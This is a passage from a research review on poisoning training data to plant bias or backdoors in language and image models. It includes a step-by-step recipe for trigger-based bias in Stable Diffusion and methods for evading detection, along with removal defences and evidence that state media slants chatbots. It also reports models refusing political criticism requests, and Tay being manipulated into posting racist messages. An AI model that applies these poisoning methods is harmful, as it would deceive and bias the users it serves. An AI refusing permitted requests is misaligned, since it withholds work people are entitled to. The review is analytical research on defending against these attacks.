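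A simpler explanation is that their scale can hardly register praise. A score of 0 means "no negativity", and the instructions to GPT-5-nano put positive and supportive answers at that end. A neutral answer contains no negativity either, so a model that went from balanced to gushing might keep the same score. The experiment shows that an attacker can easily add hostility, but testing whether praise is harder to add requires a scale that measures both positive and negative answers, like the one Bowen and colleagues used for Biden.

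Adding more poisoned data did not always make an attack more effective. Yan and colleagues' method worked about as well with 5% of the data poisoned as with 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned answers written by Llama itself had little effect until they made up the entire dataset. Das and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the text, since GPT-4 wrote the answers for Yan and colleagues' method. For an attacker with few examples, the quality of the writing may therefore matter more than the quantity.

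### What it costs to remove the slant

Das and colleagues tested two removal methods. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activations change more smoothly from one layer to the next, on the theory that backdoors cause sudden jumps. CleanGen runs a second, trusted model alongside the suspect one, and replaces words to which the suspect model gives a suspiciously high probability. These are the averages for hostile slant. General ability is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, where the clean model scored 46%:

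| How the attacker planted the slant | Negativity: before → CROW / CleanGen | General ability: before → CROW / CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues' method | 0.38 → 0.40 / 0.14 | 46% → 40% / 46% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 → 0.12 / 0.14 | 43% → 32% / 47% |
| Preference training | 0.29 → 0.16 / 0.13 | 36% → 29% / 46% |

CROW failed against the most effective attack and made the model less capable. It removed the weaker slants, but with a considerable loss of ability. It could also add slant. In one model that the attacker had tried to make favourable to abortion, negativity rose from 0.15 to 0.36 after treatment. The results don't distinguish between the harm from removing a backdoor and the harm CROW might do to any model.

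CleanGen removed nearly all the slant and preserved general ability, but it needs two models in memory at once. The test also strongly favored CleanGen, because the trusted model was the same Llama model without the backdoor. A user who has that model could use it instead of the suspect one. CleanGen would be more useful if it also worked with a smaller or weaker trusted model.

Wan and colleagues tried to remove the poison by discarding the 6.3% of training examples that a partly trained model fit worst, which eliminated half of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the attack success rate fell from about 93% to 35%, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3 points. A model trained for longer had already learned the poisoned examples, so using it to find half of them would have meant discarding 53% of the data.

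### Are larger models easier to bias?

Abbas and colleagues cite Bowen and colleagues for the view that larger models are more vulnerable, and Bowen's team has much better evidence for it. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models picked up more slant against Biden on average, but the trend became statistically significant only after four passes through the data. The trend was also modest, since a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an increase in slant of about 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1 (assuming natural logarithms in their regression).

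Google's Gemma 2 was the only family in which larger models were harder to bias, and this result held after a correction for singling the family out after seeing the results. Its smallest model was unusually easy to bias, so the larger ones may not be especially resistant. With Gemma 2 excluded, the tendency for larger models to be easier to bias was significant from the first pass.

Other comparisons of model size are less consistent. Wan and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters was more than twice as likely to misjudge texts about James Bond as one with 770 million. When they tried to make models produce useless output instead, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the most resistant. Chen and colleagues shifted GPT-3.5 further than Llama-2-7B, but the two models differ in much more than size. Das and colleagues repeated two of their attacks on a Llama model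 with 13 billion parameters and got nearly the same average negativity as with 7 billion.

Bowen and colleagues suggest two possible causes for their trend. Larger models learn more from each example, and they may also lose their safety training more easily. They propose checking whether larger models learn harmless new behaviour faster by the same margin as harmful behaviour. If they do, faster learning mostly explains the trend. A steeper trend for harmful behaviour would favour the loss of safety training as an explanation. The lowest poisoning rate they tested was 0.5%, far above what an outsider could achieve in pretraining.

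### How much the attacker controls

The attackers in these studies have very different powers:

| Study | What the attacker can do | Amount of poison | What the poison changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Add examples, in the weaker version with correct labels | 100 in about 5,000 | Judgements of texts that name a film character |
| Bowen and colleagues | Add questions with slanted answers | 25 to 100 in 5,000 | Opinion of one politician |
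| Abbas and colleagues | Add prompts with stereotyped answers | 4 to 200, or 0.1% to 5% | Toxicity towards speakers of a dialect |
| Chen and colleagues | Add slanted answers, or supply the whole dataset | 1,000 in about 53,000, or 100 to 1,000 alone | Left or right lean across subjects |
| Yavuz and Gursoy | Edit existing reviews and falsify their labels | 1% to 15% | Verdicts on reviews with a planted phrase |
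| Das and colleagues | Control all of the fine-tuning | 5% to 100% | Hostility on three topics |

Someone who can only publish web pages has less power than any of these attackers. The closest is the weaker attacker in Wan and colleagues' study, who contributes correctly labelled examples to a collection that accepts submissions. Das and colleagues' attacker doesn't need the web, and checking web data wouldn't stop a dishonest developer.

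The timing of the poisoning also favored the attackers. In all six studies, the poisoned data was the last the model was trained on before the test, except where Das and colleagues then applied CROW. A bias from pretraining would first have to survive later training, which removed most of the planted brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiment. Abbas and colleagues could make their result more informative by giving the poisoned models another round of ordinary safety training and retesting both dialects.

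## Experiments that bias image models

An attacker can bias an image model through the pictures in its training data while keeping the captions neutral, whereas biasing a language model requires text that expresses the bias, which a filter or a reader may notice.

### How pictures and words share a space

Models such as OpenAI's CLIP learn from captioned pictures. One network, f, turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a second network, g, does the same for each caption. Each list is a position in a shared space. Training raises the inner product ⟨f(picture), g(caption)⟩, a measure of closeness, for matching pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. To classify a new picture, a developer compares it with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

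Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, showed that a few false image-caption pairs can move a photograph in a model's embedding space. They paired one photograph with captions about something unrelated, such as basketball. A model can fit a false pair by moving the photograph towards the caption or the caption towards the photograph. Carlini and Terzis wanted the photograph to move, so they used several different captions, because moving one photograph is easier than moving all the captions. With three false pairs among 3 million, the model put the photograph in the attacker's chosen class (out of 1,000) in 40% of trials.

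They also planted a backdoor by adding a small patch to 300 different pictures, or 0.01% of the data. The model then assigned about half of the test pictures with the patch to the class the attacker had chosen. The 300 pictures worked about as well in a dataset of 50,000 as in one of 3 million, the same pattern that Souly and colleagues found in language models four years later. With only 75 pictures, the effect weakened once the dataset passed a million. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026), a review of later work, still describes this kind of training as susceptible to poisoning.

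Neither attack targeted a group of people. Pictures of such a group would come with many accurate captions, which would compete with the false ones. Training one of Carlini and Terzis's models took about 100 hours on one graphics processor, so a research team could test an attack on a group of people.

### Planting traits in pictures of people

Image generators such as the Stable Diffusion family learn by removing noise from pictures, using the captions as a guide. A caption rarely mentions everything in a picture. If a user asks for a doctor reading a book, the generator fills in the doctor's age, sex and skin colour based on what it has learned about those words.

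Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, used these unstated details to plant bias. Their attack works as follows:

1. Choose two ordinary words as the trigger, such as "doctor" and "reading", and an attribute to plant, such as dark skin.
2. Have GPT-4 write varied prompts that contain both words and the attribute, such as "Black doctor reading ancient medical texts".
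3. Have Midjourney, a commercial image generator, draw them.
4. Delete the attribute from the captions, so that every caption about a doctor reading now comes with a dark-skinned doctor.
5. Add ordinary pictures for each trigger word on its own, to teach the model that the attribute belongs only with the combination.

For each attack, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 400 poisoned pictures and 400 ordinary ones for each word. They then generated 6,000 pictures from 300 new prompts containing both words. The table shows how many had the planted attribute:

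| Trigger words | Planted attribute | Both words: clean → poisoned | One word: clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor, reading | Dark skin | 18% → 81% | 13% → 33% |
| professor, cinematic | Female | 9% → 69% | 15% → 49% |
| Chinese, eating | Old | 44% → 69% | 28% → 36% |
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 12% → 65% | 4% → 10% |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 14% → 50% | 20% → 22% |
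| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 7% → 47% | 7% → 10% |

Naseh and colleagues report a four- to eightfold increase. This roughly fits every attack except the one on age, where the share started high and rose by a factor of only 1.6.

The right-hand column matters for social bias because the extra ordinary pictures didn't fully confine the attribute to the combination. With "professor" alone, the share of women rose from 15% to 60%. This spread would help an attacker who wants to change how a model portrays a whole profession or nationality.

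LLaVA, a vision-language model, classified the pictures, and it agreed with human judges on 98% of a sample of 500 from the racial attack. But the prompt was "Do you see a dark-skinned person?", so a picture of a white doctor with a dark-skinned patient would also have counted.

Naseh and colleagues present the doctor attack as a way to reinforce racial stereotypes, but dark-skinned doctors and female professors contradict the usual stereotypes. They acknowledge that the same method could make a model's pictures more representative. Generators trained on unpoisoned web data already have racial biases, which are presumably harder to reverse than to strengthen. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few hundred pictures can change how a fine-tuned generator portrays people.

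In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), Duan, Yao and colleagues repeated the method on newer models, with "attractive lady" as the trigger and black skin as the attribute. The share of pictures with the attribute rose from 2% to 63% in Stable Diffusion XL and from 2% to 92% in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Why quality checks pass

The usual automatic check on an image generator is CLIPScore, which measures how close a picture and its prompt are in CLIP's shared space for images and text. In all six of Naseh and colleagues' attacks, the poisoned model scored within 0.1 points of the clean one, on scores of about 20, because the poisoned picture still shows everything the prompt describes, such as a doctor reading. A user can't detect the bias from one picture either, because it only becomes visible across many.

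The same reasoning applies to filters on training data. LAION-400M includes only image-caption pairs with a similarity score of at least 0.3, which tends to exclude pictures with the wrong caption. About 78% of the pairs that Naseh and colleagues generated passed this threshold, and the team discarded the rest. The paper is inconsistent about whether the team ran this check before or after deleting the attribute from the caption. If they ran it before, somewhat fewer of the finished pairs might pass.

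Safety filters don't help much against planted skin colour, because a person's skin colour isn't unsafe content. When Duan and colleagues ran two filters on pictures from poisoned models, one caught most of the pictures with planted blood, but neither reduced the share with planted black skin by more than 3 percentage points.

Filters can also miss hateful pictures if the hatred is coded. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to produce hateful memes, including an antisemitic caricature, when given the prompt "a photo of a cat". Twenty poisoned examples were enough for all four memes they tried, and five were enough for some. A classifier that catches more than 90% of unsafe pictures overall recognised only 44% of hateful memes. The researchers point out that an attacker could choose a trigger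 that Jewish users are likely to type, such as "a photo of a kippah", but they deliberately didn't test this.

The memes also appeared for other prompts, and they appeared more often when the prompt was closer in meaning to the trigger. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to suppress this effect, which Wu and colleagues partly did by adding correct pictures for a similar prompt. In their experiments, the attacker controls all of the fine-tuning, unlike someone who posts pictures online.

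### Detecting and removing planted bias

Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt at a defence in *AutoDebias*. They used Naseh and colleagues' method to make 17 poisoned versions of Stable Diffusion 2. Three had a planted gender, race or age, and the other 14 had a planted hairstyle, hat, facial feature or accessory, such as a mohawk or a Nike T-shirt.

AutoDebias first generates several pictures from a suspect prompt. A vision-language model then lists attributes that keep appearing although the prompt didn't ask for them, along with alternatives (a surgical cap instead of a bandana, for example). The system treats an attribute as planted if it appears in at least three pictures and

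share of pictures with the attribute − expected share > 0.6

To remove the bias, the system trains the generator further. At regular intervals, the generator produces new pictures, and a CLIP-type model scores whether they show the suspect attribute or one of the alternatives. Training then pushes the generator towards the alternatives. Between these rounds, the generator trains on ordinary captioned pictures to maintain its quality.

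With ten example pictures, the detector was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias, an existing tool for finding naturally occurring biases. However, human annotators had first removed ambiguous pictures from the test. The threshold also suits blatant attacks, such as those of Cai and colleagues, whose poisoned models showed the planted attribute in almost 90% of pictures on average. In Naseh and colleagues' tests with varied prompts, only the doctor attack raised the attribute's share by more than 60 percentage points over the clean model, so an attacker could escape detection by planting a weaker bias.

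The defender also needs to try prompts that contain the trigger. Cai and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of the attack, but it starts from prompts that may contain the trigger. Naseh and colleagues consider finding the trigger the main difficulty, since no one can generate enough pictures for every pair of common words.

After treatment, the average share of pictures with the planted attribute fell to between 12% and 20%, depending on which of three vision-language models did the judging. The abstract calls this negligible, which is generous. For race, the judges disagreed so much that the results are hard to interpret:

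| Judge | Poisoned model | After UCE | After InterpretDiffusion | After AutoDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 98% | 97% | 95% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 2% | 0% | 43% |

UCE and InterpretDiffusion are earlier methods for natural bias. They had almost no effect on the racial bias according to two judges, but according to the third they removed it almost completely and did better than AutoDebias. If all three judges rated the same pictures, at least one of them can't recognise the attribute reliably.

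Both earlier methods left more bias than AutoDebias under every judge, averaged over all 17 attacks. Cai and colleagues explain that these methods rebalance broad tendencies, such as the proportion of women, and were not built to break a strong link between particular words and one attribute. A much simpler baseline, which only penalises similarity to the unwanted attribute, came within 8 to 13 points of AutoDebias.

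Cai and colleagues rely on Naseh and colleagues' result for retraining on clean pictures and did not test it themselves. Naseh and colleagues found that the planted bias weakened as the number of clean pictures grew, but was still above the clean model's level after 50,000. The bias probably persisted because clean pictures seldom contradict the poison. Only 791 captions in LAION-400M contained both "doctor" and "reading", so a random sample of 50,000 image-caption pairs would probably contain none.

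Removing a planted bias can also go too far. AutoDebias trains the generator to show the suspect attribute as rarely as possible, and according to two of the judges, the planted age disappeared entirely. But a clean generator draws some old people and some dark-skinned doctors. The right target is the clean model's rate, which Cai and colleagues don't report, so their results don't show whether AutoDebias restored the original model's behavior or erased a group from its pictures.

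### From fine-tuning to web data

Naseh and colleagues list web crawling as one way poisoned pictures could enter training data, and the pictures and prompts for an attack cost only $13 to $18. But their experiments fine-tuned an already trained model on datasets of at most 200,000 pictures. 400 poisoned pictures make up 0.2% of a dataset that size, and the resulting model was still well above the clean model in bias. The same 400 pictures would make up 0.0001% of LAION-400M, a share 2,000 times smaller.

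However, those 400 pictures would make up a third of all the image-caption pairs in LAION-400M that mention a doctor reading. As with the small ethnic group in the earlier example, a few pictures can make up a large share of the pairs that mention an uncommon combination of words. None of these experiments planted a social attribute in the data for full pretraining, so it is unknown whether a generator responds to the poisoned share of the whole dataset or of the relevant pairs.

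Two experiments partly test whether poisoned web data can bias large image models. *Nightshade* (2023) describes a generator trained from scratch on 1 million image-caption pairs, some of which matched captions about one concept with pictures of another. The attack was harder on generators that had already learned each concept from almost a million clean examples on average. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* describes a much larger test using expired image addresses, but it changed only how a model labelled individual pictures.

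Later training may remove some planted bias. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned a generator to draw Donald Trump when asked for a joker, and the effect faded during preference training on clean data, though that training used joker prompts and so targeted the trigger. Preference data can also be poisoned. When Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of it, the share of pictures with black skin for "attractive lady" rose to between 52% and 88%. This attack assumes that the attacker submits pictures for human rating and knows which image encoder the developer uses, so it is a risk for crowdsourced data more than for web data.

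Developers who replace web captions with machine-written ones might unintentionally block the attack. The attack's central step is deleting the attribute from the caption, and a captioning program that wrote "a dark-skinned doctor reading" would restore it.

### Similar results without poisoned data

Some attacks produce the same kind of biased picture without any poisoned data. Roh, Yuan and Mao (2024), in *FAMEBIAS*, altered the numbers that represent a trigger word inside Stable Diffusion 2. They replaced the word's representation with a weighted sum:

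new representation = 1.5 × (famous person) + 0.3 × (trigger word)

Under this attack, a request for a chef could produce a picture of Donald Trump or Angela Merkel in a kitchen. Across ten occupations and eight public figures, 53% of the pictures showed the person the attacker intended. The attack requires no training, but the attacker must control the part of the system that reads the prompt. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a related method that gives pictures a subtly negative or positive mood.

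An attacker can also hide the bias in the program code distributed with a model. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, added a few lines that shift the model's internal representation in a chosen direction when they detect a trigger word. In an image search model, this raised the share of top results showing women from 15% to 65%. It also reduced how often the top result was the correct picture, from 35% to 12%. When the team gave 14 machine learning practitioners the altered files and warned them about a possible backdoor, only one found it, and in only one of the two models.

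These attackers supply or tamper with the model itself, so their success rates are no evidence about what someone could achieve by poisoning web data.

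## State media in training data

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the poison and added it to the training data themselves. Governments already publish slanted text on the web in much larger amounts, and crawlers collect it along with everything else. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the fullest attempt yet to trace an institution's influence from web pages to chatbot answers. It combines five studies of China with a comparison of 37 other countries.

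### How much state text a web corpus contains

The team started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

They compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set built from Common Crawl. They scored pairs of documents by how many five-word sequences they shared, from 0 for none to 1 for an identical set, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

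By this measure, 3.1 million CulturaX documents (1.64%) matched. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the same rate. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. State text was therefore concentrated on a few subjects, as the poison was in the example of the small ethnic group.

The paper also reports that matching documents were 41 times as common as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison is less reliable because it counts every page that shares passages with state media but only the pages that Wikipedia itself hosts. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as for state media text, the ratio fell to about 12.

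Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all those sites would still train on most of this text. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching documents shared only some passages with the state articles, and the team thinks the main cause is official phrasing that has spread across the Chinese web.

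### Whether commercial models have read it

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state media in the models. They picked 1,000 20-word phrases that were distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave five commercial models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the continuation was close to the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

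This is good evidence that the models had seen the phrases, but weak evidence of slant. Some are set phrases about Xi Jinping Thought, which a model could also have learned from a critical article that quoted them.

### Training a model on scripted news

Training a large model with and without the state text was too expensive, so the team further pretrained Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter Meta model whose original training data included very little Chinese. The team trained one version on scripted news, another on state-controlled news that the government had not scripted but that had similar topics and dates, and a third on CulturaX documents that didn't match the state-coordinated collections. It then fine-tuned all three in the same way on English instructions.

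The team asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether the answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of the base model, which had the fine-tuning but no extra pretraining. A score of 50% would mean no difference. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. After 64,000 documents, the versions gave these answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?":

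| Extra pretraining | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| CulturaX | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, a democratic country |

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the government, so some of the effect may come from training on Chinese text of any kind. Comparing the two kinds of news is more informative, because both are state-controlled and cover similar events. Scripted news had the larger effect. The shift was strongest in Chinese answers, but it also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, whose writing systems overlap with Chinese. English answers were affected too.

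The slant survived fine-tuning, unlike most of the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiment. However, the extra pretraining for this version of the model used only state text, whereas poison made up at most 0.1% of Graf and colleagues' data. The state text also came late in training, and Waight and colleagues note that later examples tend to have more influence.

No version of the model was trained on CulturaX with the matching documents left in. Comparing such a version with the third one would measure the effect of state text at its actual share of 1.64%, or about 1,000 documents in 64,000. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model, but not how far it would shift one at that share.

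### The same question in two languages

If state text has its strongest effect in its own language, a commercial model that has learned from it should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked models the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that both in each pair were in the same language. An evaluator chose the more favourable answer without knowing which had originally been in Chinese.

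Nine research assistants evaluated GPT-3.5 this way. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other subjects. When language models judged answers to a larger set of questions, the figure for China was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear preference for Britain or the United States. A general tendency to be more positive in Chinese therefore does not fully explain the gap.

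To check whether ordinary users would encounter this slant, the team repeated the test with 952 real questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and got the same result. Only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in the ChatGPT collection concerned Chinese politics. In about half of a sample of these, the user asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, rather than information or an opinion.

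Comparing a model's answers in Chinese and English can't isolate the effect of state media. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, even when the state hasn't scripted what they write. Censorship also removes criticism from the Chinese web, which would have a similar effect on a model. English text isn't neutral either, so part of the difference could reflect unusually harsh answers in English.

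Chatbots can also favour governments for reasons other than propaganda in their training data. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten models with requests for political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for five freer countries. Some refusals cited laws against insulting a monarch, so they may stem from information about those laws or from the developer's caution rather than from propaganda.

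Retrieval can also make chatbots repeat false claims more often in one language than in another. Lin and Blachez (2026) audited 11 chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* reports that the chatbots repeated false pro-China claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, and attributes the difference to the sources and systems that the chatbots rely on in each language.

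### Thirty-seven other countries

If state control of the media causes the gap, other countries with controlled media should show it too. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so that one government's media policy affects most of the text in that language. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

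The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its national language favoured its government and institutions compared with answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar or those in the national language were more critical. China wasn't one of the 37 countries, so it can't explain the result. The pattern also held in a smaller set of questions with Spanish instead of English as the comparison language. It didn't appear when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the speakers' own country.

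This is still a correlation. Countries that control the press also tend to punish ordinary people for what they post, and may differ in how much text they have online. Either could affect a model even if state media had no influence on it.

Waight and colleagues accept that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own" but argue that state control best explains the results of all six studies. That is reasonable if state control includes censorship as well as publishing. The evidence that scripted articles are the main cause is weaker, because the only study that isolates their effect used far more scripted text, relative to other Chinese text, than a real corpus contains.

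### Results on newer models

The paper's review took about a year and a half, and by then developers had replaced the models it tested. The team therefore repeated three of the studies on models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and published the results on a companion website.

All nine models in *Model Audit* were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* again found more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This time the team left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original audits that used researcher-written questions had sent refusals to the judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in the China audit. If the excluded questions were the most sensitive, the new figures cover only the less sensitive part of the original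 test.

Comparing a model's answers in two languages can miss slant that is equally strong in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the more favourable answer in Chinese only 59% of the time. But *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares models within the same language, ranked it the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. Comparing languages could also understate slant in the American models, because scripted news also shifted the English answers in the experiment with Llama 2.

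*Memorization Evidence* found that newer and larger models completed more of the state media phrases. However, the study let the new models write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the old ones, and accepted a match anywhere in the answer. It also told only the new models to continue the text without comment. These changes may account for some of the increase between generations, but they don't affect comparisons between state media phrases and ordinary ones within the same model.

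### Is this poisoning?

Data poisoning is deliberate by definition. The Chinese government, however, was scripting newspaper articles for human readers in 2012, long before chatbots were trained on them. Waight and colleagues call the way state media influences models conceptually similar to poisoning, but say it doesn't necessarily require intent. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for the politics website Good Authority, they write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, but they expect governments to try.

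State media in training data isn't poisoning in the usual sense unless the publisher intends to influence models. Dropping intent from the definition would make the term too broad to be useful. In a smaller study, Waight and colleagues found signs that official vaccination schedules also influence what models write about vaccines, and nobody would call a health ministry's website an attack. The effect on a model doesn't depend on the publisher's motive, though. If a government starts publishing the same articles partly to influence chatbots, it will be poisoning training data, and outsiders may have no way to detect the change.

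Motive matters more for defence, because someone who targets a model will study its developer's filters and adapt to them, while a newspaper editor has no reason to. The text that Waight and colleagues found had already passed through CulturaX's cleaning and deduplication, although its writers presumably weren't trying to evade either, so a deliberate campaign might get more text through.

A state can also do things that other attackers can't, such as having newspapers print half a million articles over a decade and removing its critics' text. These studies therefore show what governments can do, but provide little evidence about what an individual could achieve with a few hundred pages.

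### When publishers block crawlers

Publishers can also withdraw their text from training data, and many news organisations now block the crawlers that collect data for AI companies. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures how this has changed the balance of state media in web data, using 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. The articles were extracted from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training sets built from Common Crawl. Here "state media" includes both government-controlled outlets and editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

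In English, the share of state media pages from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Multiplying the two gives the share of each kind in the whole dataset:

| Crawl | State media | Controlled outlets | Independent outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2013 | 0.36% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| Early 2017 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
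| Mid-2025 | 0.19% | 0.18% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the data was slightly larger in 2025 than in 2013, but less than half what it was in 2017. The rise to 93% happened mostly because independent state media nearly disappeared from the data. Li and colleagues identify two sudden shifts. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. In 2024 the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less. They attribute the fall in independent pages to publishers opting out of crawling.

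Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels of State Media Monitor, a database of outlets, to every year. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. Under these labels, the United States has about 9.2 million controlled English pages in the dataset, more than Russia's 8.3 million, so "controlled" doesn't imply "hostile to the West" or even "authoritarian". The controlled share still rises from 33% to 82% with labels from 2022, so the trend doesn't depend on the relabelling.

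The figures also leave out private newspapers, so they don't show that 93% of the news in English web data comes from governments. Developers usually combine many crawls, so a model like Olmo 3 could still learn from independent articles collected before publishers blocked crawlers. The blocking should matter most for recent events, which the older crawls don't cover.

A publisher that wants payment for its work can legitimately block crawlers, and no one intends this to bias a model. But blocking makes an attacker's task easier. It removes accurate text about a subject from the training data, so planted text makes up a larger share of what remains, even if the attacker adds no new pages.

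### Small languages

State media face the least competition from other sources in languages with little text online. They make up only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2 and 1.0% of the Russian ones, but 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim minority in western China. They also account for 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. A high share doesn't always mean government control, since the state media pages in Māori (6.8% of all Māori pages) all come from independent outlets.

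The Chinese figure looks inconsistent with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX, probably mainly because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied text wherever it appeared. Of the latter's matches, 12% came from known government and news sites, which would be about 0.2% of the Chinese documents. If official phrasing spreads in other languages as it does in Chinese, Li and colleagues' figures greatly understate its reach.

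Controlled outlets supplied 58.5% of the state media pages in Uyghur, or about 17,000 of the 166,000 Uyghur pages in the dataset. That is close to the scale of the attack in the earlier example of a small ethnic group. Some of these pages may come from outside China, because the controlled label also covers Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster whose Uyghur service has been highly critical of Beijing. Pages from Chinese and US-funded outlets could bias a model in opposite directions.

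### State media in retrieval

Li and colleagues also tested how models answer when they retrieve state media articles while answering. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it. When a model was given only state media articles from the country whose language the question was in, its answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language articles, which governments write mainly for foreigners, had a stronger effect than articles in the national language.

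Giving the model articles from all the claimants made its answers more consistent across languages but reduced their agreement with Wikipedia, which Li and colleagues used as the standard of factual accuracy. Retrieving from state media lowered this agreement in 8 of 16 set-ups and raised it in 2, whereas retrieving from Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8. The Wikipedia result is partly circular, since the answers of a model given Wikipedia articles will tend to agree with them.

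The models were old by the time the paper appeared. The experiment changed the text the models were given when answering, not their training, so it can't show that state media in training data change a model's answers about a border. It does suggest that claims from state media could still appear in a chatbot's answers even if its developer removes state text from the training data.

### From political slant to social bias

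Waight and colleagues measured how favourably models write about governments, leaders and political systems, but not how models portray ethnic or religious minorities or whether they treat users from different groups differently.

State media also cover topics other than leaders. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European language model whose developers filtered Russian-language data for state propaganda, partly because they feared the model would learn anti-LGBT hate speech. The paper argues that Russian law suppresses opposing views, so web text on such topics disproportionately reflects the state's position. If so, a model trained on unfiltered Russian text could learn prejudice along with the politics. This argument is a reason for filtering, not a measurement of what an unfiltered model would do.

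Researchers could make that measurement with little extra work by extending Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2. They could compare how respectfully the versions trained on scripted news, unscripted news and ordinary web text describe Uyghurs, Tibetans and Han Chinese. They could then give the models matched requests from users who belong to each group, because a model that repeats an official account of a minority does not necessarily treat members of that minority worse.

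## Incidents and campaigns involving deployed chatbots

China's propaganda officials scripted newspaper articles for human readers, but since early 2025 researchers and journalists have described campaigns that appear to write for chatbots, run by a pro-Russian publishing network, contractors for the Israeli government and groups of protesters. Planted text can affect a chatbot's answers through training or retrieval, and users can also manipulate a chatbot while talking to it. Journalists often call all of this poisoning, although the term applies only to planting text in training data.

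### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenager, on Twitter. Within a day, users got it to post racist messages. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after it had tweeted more than 96,000 times.

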